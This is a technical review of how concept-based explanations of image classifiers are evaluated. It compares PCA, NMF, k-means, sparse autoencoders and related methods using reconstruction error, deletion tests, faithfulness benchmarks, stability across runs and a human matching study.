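In an invented example, a layer produces two numbers for each photograph. The first describes the background and is 0 or 20. The second describes a pale bar on the wing and is 0 or 2. All four combinations are equally common, so the first number has a variance of 100 and the second has a variance of 1. The classifier chooses between a barred species, whose score is the second number, and a plain species, whose score is always 1.

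When PCA can keep only one concept, it keeps the background, because the background varies most, and replaces the wing bar with its mean. The last column shows a dictionary that keeps the wing bar and replaces the background with its mean.

| Photograph | Original | Background kept | Wing bar kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bird, dark background | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (10, 0) |
| Plain bird, bright background | (20, 0) | (20, 1) | (10, 0) |
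| Barred bird, dark background | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (10, 2) |
| Barred bird, bright background | (20, 2) | (20, 1) | (10, 2) |

Dropping the wing bar removes 1 of the 101 units of variance, so R² is 0.99. But the barred species now scores 1 in every photograph, the same as the plain species. The classifier has lost all the information it relied on, so it can match its original labels only half the time, however it breaks the tie.

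Keeping only the wing bar loses 100 of the 101 units, so R² is 0.01, but every score and label is unchanged. This dictionary is nearly worthless by reconstruction error, even though it contains everything the classifier needs.

A real network is unlikely to be this lopsided in its last layer, because training tends to enlarge the differences between classes there. The example is more realistic for earlier layers and for fine distinctions between species that share most of their features. If a dictionary covers a single species whose birds all have the bar, PCA would preserve the bar in its mean, even without a concept for it.

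### Removing and adding concepts

Rerunning the network on Â tests the whole dictionary at once. An explanation usually also ranks the concepts, for example by listing the saw blade as the main reason for the answer "chain saw". This ranking needs a separate test, because a concept can help rebuild the activations without contributing much to the prediction, as asphalt does in pictures of police vans.

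Fel, Picard and colleagues test CRAFT's rankings with deletion and insertion curves. For deletion, the evaluator starts with a photograph's full code, sets the coefficient of the most important concept to zero, rebuilds the activation, runs *g* and records the class score. The evaluator repeats these steps with the next most important concept until every coefficient is zero. Insertion starts from an empty code and restores the concepts in the same order. A good ranking makes the score drop quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion, and the area under each curve summarises the result.

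In a linear last layer, a concept vₖ with coefficient uₖ contributes uₖ(vₖ · w) to the score. Suppose there are three concepts:

- the first is present in the amount 2 and adds 3 per unit, for a contribution of 6
- the second is present in the amount 3 and adds 1 per unit, for a contribution of 3
- the third is present in the amount 0.25 and adds 4 per unit, for a contribution of 1

Deleting the three concepts in order of contribution, largest first, lowers the score from 10 to 4, then 1, then 0, and the area under the curve is 10. A ranking by gradient uses only the change in score per unit of each concept, so it puts the third concept first. The score then falls from 10 to 9, then 3, then 0, and the area is 17.

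CRAFT ranks concepts by Sobol indices. It multiplies the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, many times over, and measures how much of the resulting variation in the score is due to each concept, including its interactions with the others. On more than 100,000 images, this ranking gave steeper curves than TCAV, the gradient-based score that ACE uses. The result also held for concepts from PCA and two other factorisation methods. (CRAFT's experiments with people address a separate question, whether the concepts help anyone understand the model.)

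But Sobol indices are not always the best choice. Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that four other importance methods, including removing each concept and recording the change, give optimal curves in the layer just before the class scores. The proof relies on contributions being additive there, which makes sorting by contribution the best order. In this linear case, a Sobol index is proportional to the square of the contribution, so it loses the sign. A concept that lowers the score by 5 would rank above one that raises it by 3, and deleting the first concept would raise the score.

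These curves test the ranking of the concepts in a given dictionary. They start from the score of the rebuilt activation, so they can't show the effect of anything missing from the dictionary. In the wing-bar example, PCA's one concept is the background. Deleting it correctly leaves the score at 1, but the curve doesn't show the effect of the wing bar. An evaluator should therefore report the original activation's score next to the score at the start of the deletion curve.

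### Activations that no photograph produces

Deleting a concept can create an activation unlike any the network produces from a real photograph. If a layer encodes a bird's head and body together in every training image, removing the head leaves a combination that the later layers have never processed. Their output may then reflect how they behave on unfamiliar inputs more than how they use the head. PCA's negative values pose some of the same risk even when no concept is deleted.

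Setting a coefficient to zero may not remove the concept either. In NMF, a zero coefficient does mean the concept is absent. But PCA subtracts the mean first, so zero means an average amount of the concept, and setting the wing-bar coefficient to zero gives every bird half a bar. Averaging over realistic values of the concept would be more accurate, but it requires a good model of which activations are realistic and a lot of computation.

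Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, ran into this problem when they raised SAE concepts to very high values, instead of removing them, and recorded how CLIP's probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of words. Of 12,000 concepts in a late layer, 1,322 passed their threshold for a focused effect. Others had almost no effect or affected hundreds of words. These other concepts may not matter to CLIP's output, or may work only in combination, in which case the edit could have pushed the activations too far from normal. The vocabulary may also lack the right word for them.

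The last layer of a ResNet50 is a partial exception. It computes class scores as a linear function of its input, so removing a concept changes each score by exactly that concept's contribution, however unrealistic the edited activation is. The evaluator still has to decide what counts as removing a concept, but unpredictable behaviour in later layers is a concern only when the activations come from an earlier layer.

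### The 2026 benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that these tests have made concept-based explanations look more faithful than they are. They note that papers proposing a new method have tended to introduce a new measure too. To delete a concept, ACE paints its pixels grey, a method called MCD fills them in with plausible content, and CRAFT sets the concept's coefficients to zero. Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether, arguing that they produce unrealistic activations and that there is no clean way to remove a concept.

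They object to the ICE test for three reasons. First, a person using the explanation could not rebuild a 2,048-number activation and run the network on it. Second, the test does not use the importance scores that the explanation displays, so it cannot detect wrong scores. Third, it checks only the top label or the correct class, so it misses errors in all the other outputs.

Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, predicts each class score directly from what the explanation contains:

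predicted score for class c = αc₁uc₁ + αc₂uc₂ + … + αcₖucₖ

Here ucₖ is the amount of concept *k* in the photograph, according to class *c*'s dictionary, and αcₖ is the concept's stated importance for that class. SURF's two error measures are the mean absolute difference in scores over all classes and half the summed absolute difference in probabilities. The second measure runs from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for completely different ones.

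To check the measures, Kumar and Ahuja took a ResNet50 trained further on Caltech-101, a set of 101 object classes, and used its own class weights as a perfect explanation. They then randomised the importance scores, and then the concepts as well. Scores on a sound measure should get worse at each step. SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.862 and then 0.883. ICE's test still gave a perfect result with random importance scores, because it doesn't use them. The test from ConceptSHAP, a method for finding concepts that preserve the model's accuracy, did worse. It trains a small network to rebuild the activations, and one version of the test matched the model's labels 9% of the time with the perfect explanation and 97.6% of the time with the fully random one.

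Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods on held-out images, with five concepts per class. CDISCO factorises the activations using a method related to PCA. MCD allows each concept to span several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD extends MCD with image segmentation. The last row of the table comes from the randomisation check.

| Method | Mean score error | Probability error | Same label |
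|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random concepts and importance | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the model, for two reasons. First, most methods fit a separate dictionary to each class, so scoring one photograph for 101 classes means using 100 dictionaries fitted to other classes. Second, most methods do not aim to reproduce the class scores. ICE and MCD can account for the full score only by including the residual, the w · e term above, which cannot be shown to a user as a concept.

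The table supports a narrower conclusion for some methods. CRAFT's probability error is about the same as that of random concepts, but its predictions have the right top label in 90.6% of cases, against 1.3% for random concepts, so its concepts must carry a good deal of information about the class. Part of its probability error probably comes from the scale of its importance scores. If a method reports vₖ · w as the importance of concept *k*, the SURF sum equals w · â, which is the score of the rebuilt activation apart from the constant *b*. CRAFT instead reports Sobol indices, which are shares of variance. They were designed to rank concepts, and multiplying them by the codes need not give numbers on the scale of the class scores. If the resulting scores are too small, all 101 classes get nearly equal probabilities, even when the right class ranks first. Similarly, in the randomisation check,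 random importance scores with perfect concepts kept the top label in 97.5% of cases.

Results were similar on a second task, CelebA, a set of face photographs with yes-or-no attributes. CRAFT matched the network's answers only 19.6% of the time, far below the 50% expected from coin flips, while MCD matched 96.6% and the SAE 81.9%. CRAFT's codes and Sobol indices are never negative, so their weighted sum cannot be negative either, which makes it hard to produce a "no". Kumar and Ahuja's criticism still applies to the explanation as a user sees it, because someone who multiplies the displayed amounts by the displayed importance scores will get the wrong answer. The low match rate is weaker evidence that the concepts themselves are wrong.

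The ranking also depends on the measure. In Kumar and Ahuja's further tests on VGG11, an older image network, the SAE had the lowest errors in both scores and probabilities, but it matched the network's top label for only 62.4% of images, compared with 93.7% for ICE. On a third task, estimating age from photographs of faces, the SAE's predictions differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. The network's predictions differed from the true ages by 5.14 years.

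Adding concepts improved ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO only slightly or made them worse on at least one measure. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, at which point an evaluator could reasonably stop adding concepts. SURF applies only to the final linear layer, so evaluators can't use it to test concepts from earlier in the network. The developers of the seven methods do not appear to have published a reply.

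### What matching outputs leave open

In the rerun test, *g* receives only the rebuilt activation, not the codes, the example images or the concepts' names. If an evaluator renamed "wing bar" as "branch", every agreement score would stay the same. SURF does use the codes and importance scores, but not the names. *FaCT* (2025) presents a network built to be explained through concepts, with class scores that break down exactly into contributions from them, but cautions that even this does not guarantee that people can interpret the concepts.

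Deleting a concept comes closer to showing that the network depends on its direction, but the direction may not match its name. Suppose most photographs of the barred species show it in conifers, and one concept responds to both the bar and conifer needles. Its top images all show a barred wing, so a viewer calls it "wing bar". The rebuilt activations give the same predictions as the originals, and deleting the concept lowers the barred species' score. Both results would be the same if the network relied only on the needles. To separate the effect of the bar from that of the needles, the evaluator would need photographs of barred birds on other perches and plain birds in conifers.

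## Why different sets of concepts can have the same error

Reconstruction error and prediction agreement depend only on the rebuilt activations, Â. Many dictionaries produce exactly the same Â, so they get the same scores on these tests, however many photographs the evaluator uses. Extraction methods add constraints that narrow the choice, but on real activations these generally don't guarantee a single answer.

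### One reconstruction, many dictionaries

Start with codes U and a dictionary V, which rebuild the activations as UVᵀ. Take any invertible matrix R with one row and one column per concept, and replace the codes with UR and the dictionary with V(R⁻¹)ᵀ. The new reconstruction is

UR · (V(R⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = U · R · R⁻¹ · Vᵀ = UVᵀ

R cancels, so every entry of Â stays the same, as do the MSE, R² and all the network's predictions. The same holds for held-out photographs if their codes are also multiplied by R. SURF, which multiplies codes by importance scores, has the same problem, because every predicted class score stays the same if the importance scores α change to R⁻¹α.

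If R only reorders the concepts or multiplies each by a positive number, a viewer still sees the same top images. Other choices of R mix the concepts together.

Suppose a layer produces two numbers per patch, and the concepts are "beak", (1, 0), and "stripes", (0, 1). Three patches show a beak, stripes, and both. Rotating the two concepts by 45 degrees gives the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and both pairs rebuild all three patches exactly:

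| Patch | Activation | Codes for beak and stripes | Codes for the rotated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak only | (2, 0) | 2, 0 | 1.41, −1.41 |
| Stripes only | (0, 2) | 0, 2 | 1.41, 1.41 |
| Both | (2, 2) | 2, 2 | 2.83, 0 |

The first rotated concept responds to beaks and to stripes, and most strongly when both are present. The second measures stripes minus beak, which would be hard to name from example images. The reconstruction error is zero with either the original pair of concepts or the rotated pair.

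PCA also returns the rotated pair for these three patches, apart from order and sign, because the patches vary most along the line from "beak only" to "stripes only". So a method can have a unique answer that still mixes beak and stripes.

In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) describe this problem, known as non-identifiability, as a fundamental limit on finding concepts without labels. They point out that small changes to an SAE's sparsity, size or starting point can produce a very different dictionary with a similar error.

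### What non-negativity and sparsity add

NMF rules out the rotated pair, because one of its directions contains a negative number and the beak-only patch needs a negative code. Beak and stripes are the only two non-negative concepts that fit these patches. Adding non-negative amounts of two concepts can only give activations that lie between them. Since (2, 0) and (0, 2) lie on the two edges of the non-negative quadrant, the concepts must point along those edges.

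The clean pair is also sparser here, with four non-zero codes against five for the rotated pair. The usual SAE penalty, the sum of the absolute codes, is lower for the clean pair too, at 8 against 8.49.

But this preference depends on which patches the method is fitted to. If the activations are (2, 2), (3, 3) and (2, 0), the clean pair needs five non-zero codes and the rotated pair only four, because the rotated pair's first concept can reconstruct (2, 2) and (3, 3) by itself. The penalty is now lower for the rotated pair too, at 9.90 against 12. When two parts usually occur together, a concept for the combination makes the codes sparser.

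Requiring non-negative values doesn't fix this. The non-negative concepts (1, 0) and (1, 1) rebuild these three patches with only three non-zero codes. A viewer might call the first concept "beak", yet its code is zero in two of the three patches that contain a beak. In real photographs, a bird's eye and beak usually appear together, so a sparse method may well return a single "face" concept. People might find that concept clear, but the method would have chosen it because the parts often occur together, and the network might still use them separately.

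### When the concepts are unique

*On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, a 2017 paper, defines a factorisation as identifiable if every solution matches the true one except for the order and scale of the concepts. Early proofs of identifiability relied on a condition called separability. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, a 2025 paper, traces this condition to the analysis of hyperspectral images, where it means that each material has at least one pixel containing only that material. For bird photographs, separability would require each concept to appear alone in at least one patch.

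The patches (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) meet this condition. In the second set of patches, stripes never appear without a beak, so NMF could return (0, 1), (1, 1) or anything in between as the second concept.

A separable dictionary must also give each concept a channel that no other concept uses. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that most datasets do not satisfy separability for both codes and dictionary. NMF is also unique under the weaker condition that the codes and dictionary are both "sufficiently scattered". Roughly, no concept needs a patch to itself, but each must be absent from some patches, and the other concepts must be well spread out across the data. These theorems assume an exact factorisation, and NMF's errors on real networks are large, so the theorems do not guarantee that its concepts are unique.

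For sparse coding, the first question is whether the codes are unique when the dictionary is known. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, summarise the classical answer: they are, if few enough concepts are active and the concepts are distinct enough. A standard sufficient condition is

number of active concepts < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

where μ is the largest cosine between any two concepts. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. If μ is 0.1, the condition allows five active concepts. Fel, Lubana and colleagues report a coherence, which normally means this largest cosine, of at least 0.56 for their ordinary SAEs on DINOv2. The condition then allows only one active concept, whereas these SAEs use about 200 of their 2,000. The codes could still be unique, but this theorem doesn't show that they are.

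When the dictionary is unknown as well, the guarantees need further assumptions, such as enough data and a starting point close to the true dictionary. Researchers can test recovery in simulations, where they know the true directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. Four types of SAE had the same reconstruction error, with an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest codes, recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

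The way SAEs are trained is part of the problem. In simulations by Choi and colleagues, with all directions equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 3,072 true directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98. With 12,288 directions, the average fell to 0.18. Their method, which optimises the code for each activation instead of using an encoder, achieved near-perfect recovery in all 16 settings they tried. The data therefore contained enough information to find the directions even where ordinary SAEs did not find them.

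### What a larger dictionary changes

A larger dictionary usually has a lower error, but the extra concepts aren't necessarily new. Suppose k-means puts two striped patches, (0, 2) and (0, 4), in one cluster. The cluster's centre is (0, 3), and the squared error is 2. Using two clusters reduces the error to zero, but only splits "stripes" into "faint stripes" and "bold stripes".

This is called feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which studies language models, gives the example of a punctuation concept that splits into question marks, full stops and commas. It also cites a finding that when researchers doubled the size of an SAE's dictionary, only a third of the concepts in the larger dictionary were new. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning splits hierarchies of concepts even when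 the network contains them, so splitting does not show that the network lacks the broader concept.

A larger dictionary can also stop a concept from responding to some of the patches that contain it. The first three patches were (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). If we add a third concept, (1, 1), to "beak" and "stripes", the patch with both parts needs one non-zero code instead of two. The total for the three patches falls from four to three, and the error stays at zero. But neither "beak" nor "stripes" now responds to the patch with both parts.

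In a language model, feature absorption might mean that a concept for female names responds to every such name except "Lily", because "Lily" has its own concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formal result that absorption can lower the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction. It also reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 across a range of dictionaries, with higher rates in larger and sparser ones. Very small dictionaries have a different problem, called hedging, in which one concept merges several correlated parts.

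Top images can't reveal absorption because they show only cases where the concept is active. An evaluator who has named a concept "beak" should also look for beaks in photographs where the concept's code is zero.

Rocchi and colleagues found a similar trade-off on CUB and ImageNet when they compared SAE dictionaries with the directions learned by concept bottleneck models. With larger dictionaries, combinations of SAE concepts could reconstruct more of those directions, but individual concepts matched the directions less closely. Dictionaries with about two concepts per channel gave the best balance.

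### Refitting the dictionary

A low error cannot show that a dictionary is unique, so an evaluator can check by fitting a second one and comparing the two. The evaluator changes either the training images or the random seed, which sets the method's random starting point, and keeps everything else fixed. The evaluator then calculates the cosine similarity between every concept in one dictionary and every concept in the other, and uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair the concepts one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.

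The result is usually an average cosine or the share of concepts with a close match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a cosine above 0.7 as a match. In the beak example, each clean concept has a cosine of 0.71 with its rotated partner, so both pairs would narrowly count as matches, even though one of the rotated concepts responds to both parts. Unrelated directions in a layer with hundreds of channels usually have a cosine near zero, so 0.7 is far above chance, but it still allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

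Fel, Boutin and colleagues ran this check in their 2023 comparison by refitting each method on subsets of 1,000 images. For ResNet50, instability was 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means. Lower is better, so these figures are presumably cosine distances (one minus the cosine). The order is reversed for reconstruction error, which is lowest for PCA and highest for k-means.

PCA can be unstable even though its answer for a given matrix is normally unique. If we add a fourth patch with neither part, (0, 0), to the three in the beak example, the activations vary equally in every direction. Every rotation of PCA's directions then fits equally well, and a small change in the data determines which one it returns. In real layers, many of the later directions have similar variances and can rotate in the same way. The sign of each PCA direction is arbitrary, so the comparison should also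 ignore it.

Some of the advantage of NMF and k-means may come from the measure. ResNet50's activations are never negative at this layer, so two NMF concepts or two k-means centres cannot have a negative cosine similarity, even if they are unrelated. An evaluator can estimate this effect by matching dictionaries from two different classes and using that score as a baseline.

Two dictionaries can contain the same information even when their individual concepts have low similarity. The clean and rotated pairs, for example, span the same plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found something similar in SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Unstable concepts had little individual effect, but they reflected low-dimensional spaces that recurred across runs. Each run divided these spaces differently. Stable concepts carried most of the information needed for reconstruction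 and prediction.

An evaluator can also compare how matched concepts affect the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) removes matched concepts and tests whether the effects agree. On DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Archetypal SAEs and their starting point

Fel, Lubana and colleagues designed Archetypal SAE to make SAEs more stable. An ordinary SAE can place a concept anywhere in activation space, while an archetypal one builds it as a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so the method first reduces them to 32,000 k-means centres, c₁, c₂ and so on:

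concept = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + a small correction

The strict version has no correction. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, learns one but limits its length, which lets it reconstruct activations more accurately.

The researchers trained each method four times on the same data with different seeds. On DINOv2, the average cosine between matched concepts was 0.54 for a TopK SAE and 0.93 for RA-SAE, although the two reconstructed activations almost equally well. The two NMF variants had much higher errors but were about as stable as RA-SAE. The researchers interpret the 0.54 to mean that roughly half the concepts survived and half were replaced. The same average could also mean that every concept had turned by about 57 degrees, so the full distribution of cosines is worth reporting.

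In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) dispute the explanation given for this stability. All archetypal runs start from the same dictionary of k-means centres, while each ordinary SAE run starts from a different random dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung tracked the distance between two runs during training on activations from Pythia-160m, a small language model. Archetypal runs with the shared start stayed at a distance of zero throughout. When they started from random dictionaries instead, they ended about 0.35 apart, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs.

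The measure can also make different concepts look similar, because concepts that all lie far from zero in the same general direction have high cosines even when they differ in important ways. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. Subtracting the mean lowered the average cosine between DINOv2's k-means centres from 0.298 to about zero. The Archetypal SAE paper describes standardising the activations, which would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

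The language-model runs suggest that the stability comes more from the shared start than from the constraint. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the constraint helps in other ways, and one of the original experiments suggests that it might. Fel, Lubana and colleagues made collages of four objects and tested whether each kind of object had its own concept. The archetypal SAEs averaged 94% to 96% accuracy, against 80% to 83% for ordinary SAEs. Because each collage contained only four of 9 to 20 possible objects, a concept that never responded would be right 56% to 80% of the time, so the ordinary SAEs' scores are less impressive than they look.

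### Stable concepts without a clear meaning

A concept that reappears with different images and an independent random seed is less likely to be an accident of one fit. In simulations, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between agreement across seeds and recovery of the true directions. But those directions were random vectors with no meaning for people.

The dictionary with one entry per channel has zero error and is perfectly stable, but it is often hard to interpret. The photographs can also cause stable concepts to mix features. If a bird species with a wing bar nearly always perches in conifers, every subset of the photographs will contain that association, and refitting may return the same blend of wing bar and needles each time. Similarly, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that sparse codes and nearly perpendicular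 concepts in SAEs do not guarantee that people will understand the result.

An unstable concept may be meaningful but rare. If a marking appears in one photograph in 1,000, more than a third of random subsets of 1,000 photographs will not contain it, so no method could find it in those subsets.

### Trained dictionaries against random ones

The *Sanity Checks* paper also asks how much SAEs gain from learning their concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, with further experiments on Llama-3-8B. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

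- a frozen decoder, whose concept directions are random and never change
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values
- a frozen encoder, which fixes the random weights that determine what each concept responds to, apart from its threshold

These results are for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well a single concept identifies a property of a text, such as its topic, where 0.50 is chance. Editing measures whether changing the codes alters one fact, such as the country a city is in, without affecting others.

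| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on an automatic interpretability test, and the trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful concepts.

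The paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong for reconstruction. Trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The soft-frozen version is also only partly random, because training can still change its directions considerably. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of about 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to that starting value. The fully frozen versions are cleaner baselines, and their reconstruction was much worse.

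For vision, the paper compares trained and untrained SAEs only by eye, on CLIP. Some concepts from the trained SAEs in layers 3 and 9 looked clearer than those from the untrained ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Without scores, it is hard to tell how far the language-model results apply to image networks. Other researchers have since scored untrained SAEs against concepts learned from CUB's attributes.

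## A direct comparison: the 2021 study of k-means, PCA and NMF

The tests so far compare extraction methods by calculation alone. In their study of ICE, published as a preprint in 2020 and at the AAAI conference in 2021, Zhang and colleagues also showed the concepts to people. They compared k-means, PCA and NMF on prediction agreement and on how well participants recognised the concepts. They did not report the error in the activations themselves, so the study doesn't show how interpretability relates to reconstruction error.

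### Prediction agreement

The agreement test used a standard ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, cut after its last convolutional block (layer4 in PyTorch). For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers fitted dictionaries of 5 to 50 concepts to training images and scored them on held-out images.

PCA came first, NMF a close second and k-means last. All three improved with more concepts, but NMF fell further behind PCA. The preprint *Improving Interpretability of CNN Models Using Non-Negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) suggests that this is because PCA keeps its existing directions and adds the one that captures the most remaining variance, whereas NMF has to fit a new set of concepts at every size. PCA also benefits from its mean, which acts as an extra concept.

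Reconstruction error gave the same ranking in Fel, Boutin and colleagues' 2023 comparison, so an evaluator who relied on either measure would choose PCA.

### The matching task

For the human part of the study, the researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They kept the ResNet50 on ImageNet and added Inception-V3, also trained on ImageNet, and a ResNet50 fine-tuned on CUB. Combining these three settings with the three methods gave nine groups. The survey was completed by 157 people, or about 17 per group.

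Each question concerned one class, such as a bird species. The researchers fitted ten concepts to the class and kept the five with the highest weights in the class score. Each concept appeared as a row of five example photographs with the relevant area highlighted. A new photograph with one area highlighted appeared beside the rows, and the participant chose the row it most likely belonged to. Someone guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

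Participants also described each concept in one or two words. The researchers did not offer a list of labels, because an unsure participant could have picked the closest one and made the concept seem clearer than it was. To measure how much participants agreed, the researchers converted the labels to GloVe vectors, which are similar for words used in similar contexts, and averaged the cosine similarity between participants' labels. Participants answered five practice questions and 15 scored ones, then completed a questionnaire about the quality of the explanations. The survey took about 30 minutes and paid $5, with a $1 bonus for high accuracy.

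This table gives the average matching accuracy, with the standard deviation across participants:

| Setting | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% ± 9.2 | 66.3% ± 13.8 | 37.8% ± 5.9 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% ± 18.6 | 44.8% ± 13.2 | 40.0% ± 8.6 |
| ResNet50, CUB | 81.1% ± 8.4 | 78.6% ± 15.5 | 57.0% ± 11.6 |

PCA came last in every setting, and NMF's lead over it was statistically significant each time (p < 0.001). For ResNet50 on ImageNet, where both tests used the same network, PCA agreed best with the network but produced the concepts that people found hardest to match. Three methods are too few to establish a general trade-off between agreement and interpretability, but this result shows that good agreement does not guarantee recognisable concepts.

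Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses. If participants either recognised a concept or guessed at random, an accuracy of *a* means they recognised (*a* − 0.2)/0.8 of the concepts. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, this share is 68% for NMF, 58% for k-means and 22% for PCA. On CUB, PCA's share rises to 46%.

### Where the methods did not differ

NMF's lead over k-means was significant only for Inception-V3 (p = 0.006). It narrowly missed significance for ResNet50 on ImageNet (p = 0.053), and on CUB the difference was small (p = 0.558). Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF's concepts are at least as interpretable as those of k-means. The CUB result alone doesn't establish this, because with 17 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for NMF's lead runs from about −6 to 11 percentage points, so k-means could be slightly better. But the evidence as a whole favours NMF, which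 leads by an average of 9.5 points over the three settings, about 3.5 times the standard error.

According to the paper's text, k-means also beat PCA with p < 0.001. This is true of the two ResNet50 settings, but the paper's table gives p = 0.251 for Inception-V3. On the same 20 ImageNet classes, k-means scored 21.5 points lower with Inception-V3 than with ResNet50. That drop is larger than the gap between k-means and NMF in any setting, so the choice of network can matter as much as the choice between these two methods.

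The similarity of participants' labels differed clearly between methods only on CUB, where it was 0.70 for both NMF and k-means and 0.59 for PCA. On ImageNet, NMF was again highest and PCA lowest, but the overall differences were not significant. This measure may not be very sensitive, because people describing parts of the same animal will use related words such as "head" and "ear" even when they have different parts in mind.

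Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and an evaluation based only on their opinions would have missed most of PCA's deficit. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the PCA group was the most confident, at 78.3%, although it got only 37.8% of the answers right. The PCA group was noticeably less confident than the others only on CUB. The questionnaire asked whether people understood the explanations and found them satisfying, sufficient and complete. Of the 12 comparisons (four ratings in three settings), only satisfaction on CUB showed a significant difference, with averages of 4.1 out of 5 for k-means, 3.7 for NMF and 3.0 for PCA.

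### The geometric explanation

Zhang and colleagues explain PCA's result with a diagram whose axes are "mouth" and "eyes". They assume that only positive amounts of a concept are meaningful, because the activations are never negative. Four patches with invented activations illustrate the argument: (4, 0), (0, 4), (1, 1) and (3, 3), where the first number stands for the mouth and the second for the eyes.

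- NMF rebuilds all four patches from the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), one for each part of the face.
- k-means needs four clusters to rebuild them exactly. Two of the centres, (1, 1) and (3, 3), lie in the same direction from zero, so a viewer would see two concepts that look much alike.
- PCA starts from the mean, (2, 2). Its first direction is (1, −1), which means more mouth and less eyes, and its second is (1, 1), more of both. Moving more than two steps from the mean along the first direction gives a negative amount of eyes.

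PCA and NMF both reconstruct the patches perfectly with two concepts, but only NMF's concepts correspond to separate parts. The k-means concepts point in sensible directions but overlap. Even if each candidate is clear on its own, this overlap would hurt k-means in the matching task, because participants have to tell five candidates apart.

The diagram illustrates the result but does not test it independently. It assumes that the meaningful concepts lie on the axes, where NMF has the best chance of finding them. It also implies that k-means should do better than PCA, but there was no clear difference between them with Inception-V3.

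Fel and colleagues suggest a further reason. The activations of one class lie close together in the last layer, so perpendicular directions may not suit the variation that remains within the class. They add that perpendicular directions could be useful when studying all classes at once. The ICE study fitted its dictionaries to single classes, so its result may not apply to a PCA dictionary for all of ImageNet or CUB.

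### Could the design explain PCA's low score?

Differences between participants are unlikely to explain NMF's lead over PCA. With 17 people per group, the lead is at least 4.5 times its standard error in every setting.

The small number of concepts is a bigger weakness. Everyone in a group apparently answered the same 15 questions, so the group's score depends on 15 target concepts. In the PCA group for ResNet50 on ImageNet, the standard deviation of participants' scores was 5.9 points, less than the value of one question. If each answer had a 37.8% chance of being correct, independently of the others, it would have been about 12.5 points. Participants therefore probably got mostly the same questions right. In the extreme case, where a whole group either recognises a concept or misses it, NMF's lead in that setting is about 11 concepts to 6. Across the three settings it is about 33 to 20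 out of 45, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. PCA's deficit is probably real, but its size is much less certain than the p-values suggest.

The researchers excluded participants who scored below 20%, the level expected from guessing. This probably helped PCA, whose groups presumably had the most guessers. Someone who guesses on all 15 questions has a 40% chance of being excluded, and the guessers who remain score 27% on average, so the rule raises the average most in groups with many guessers.

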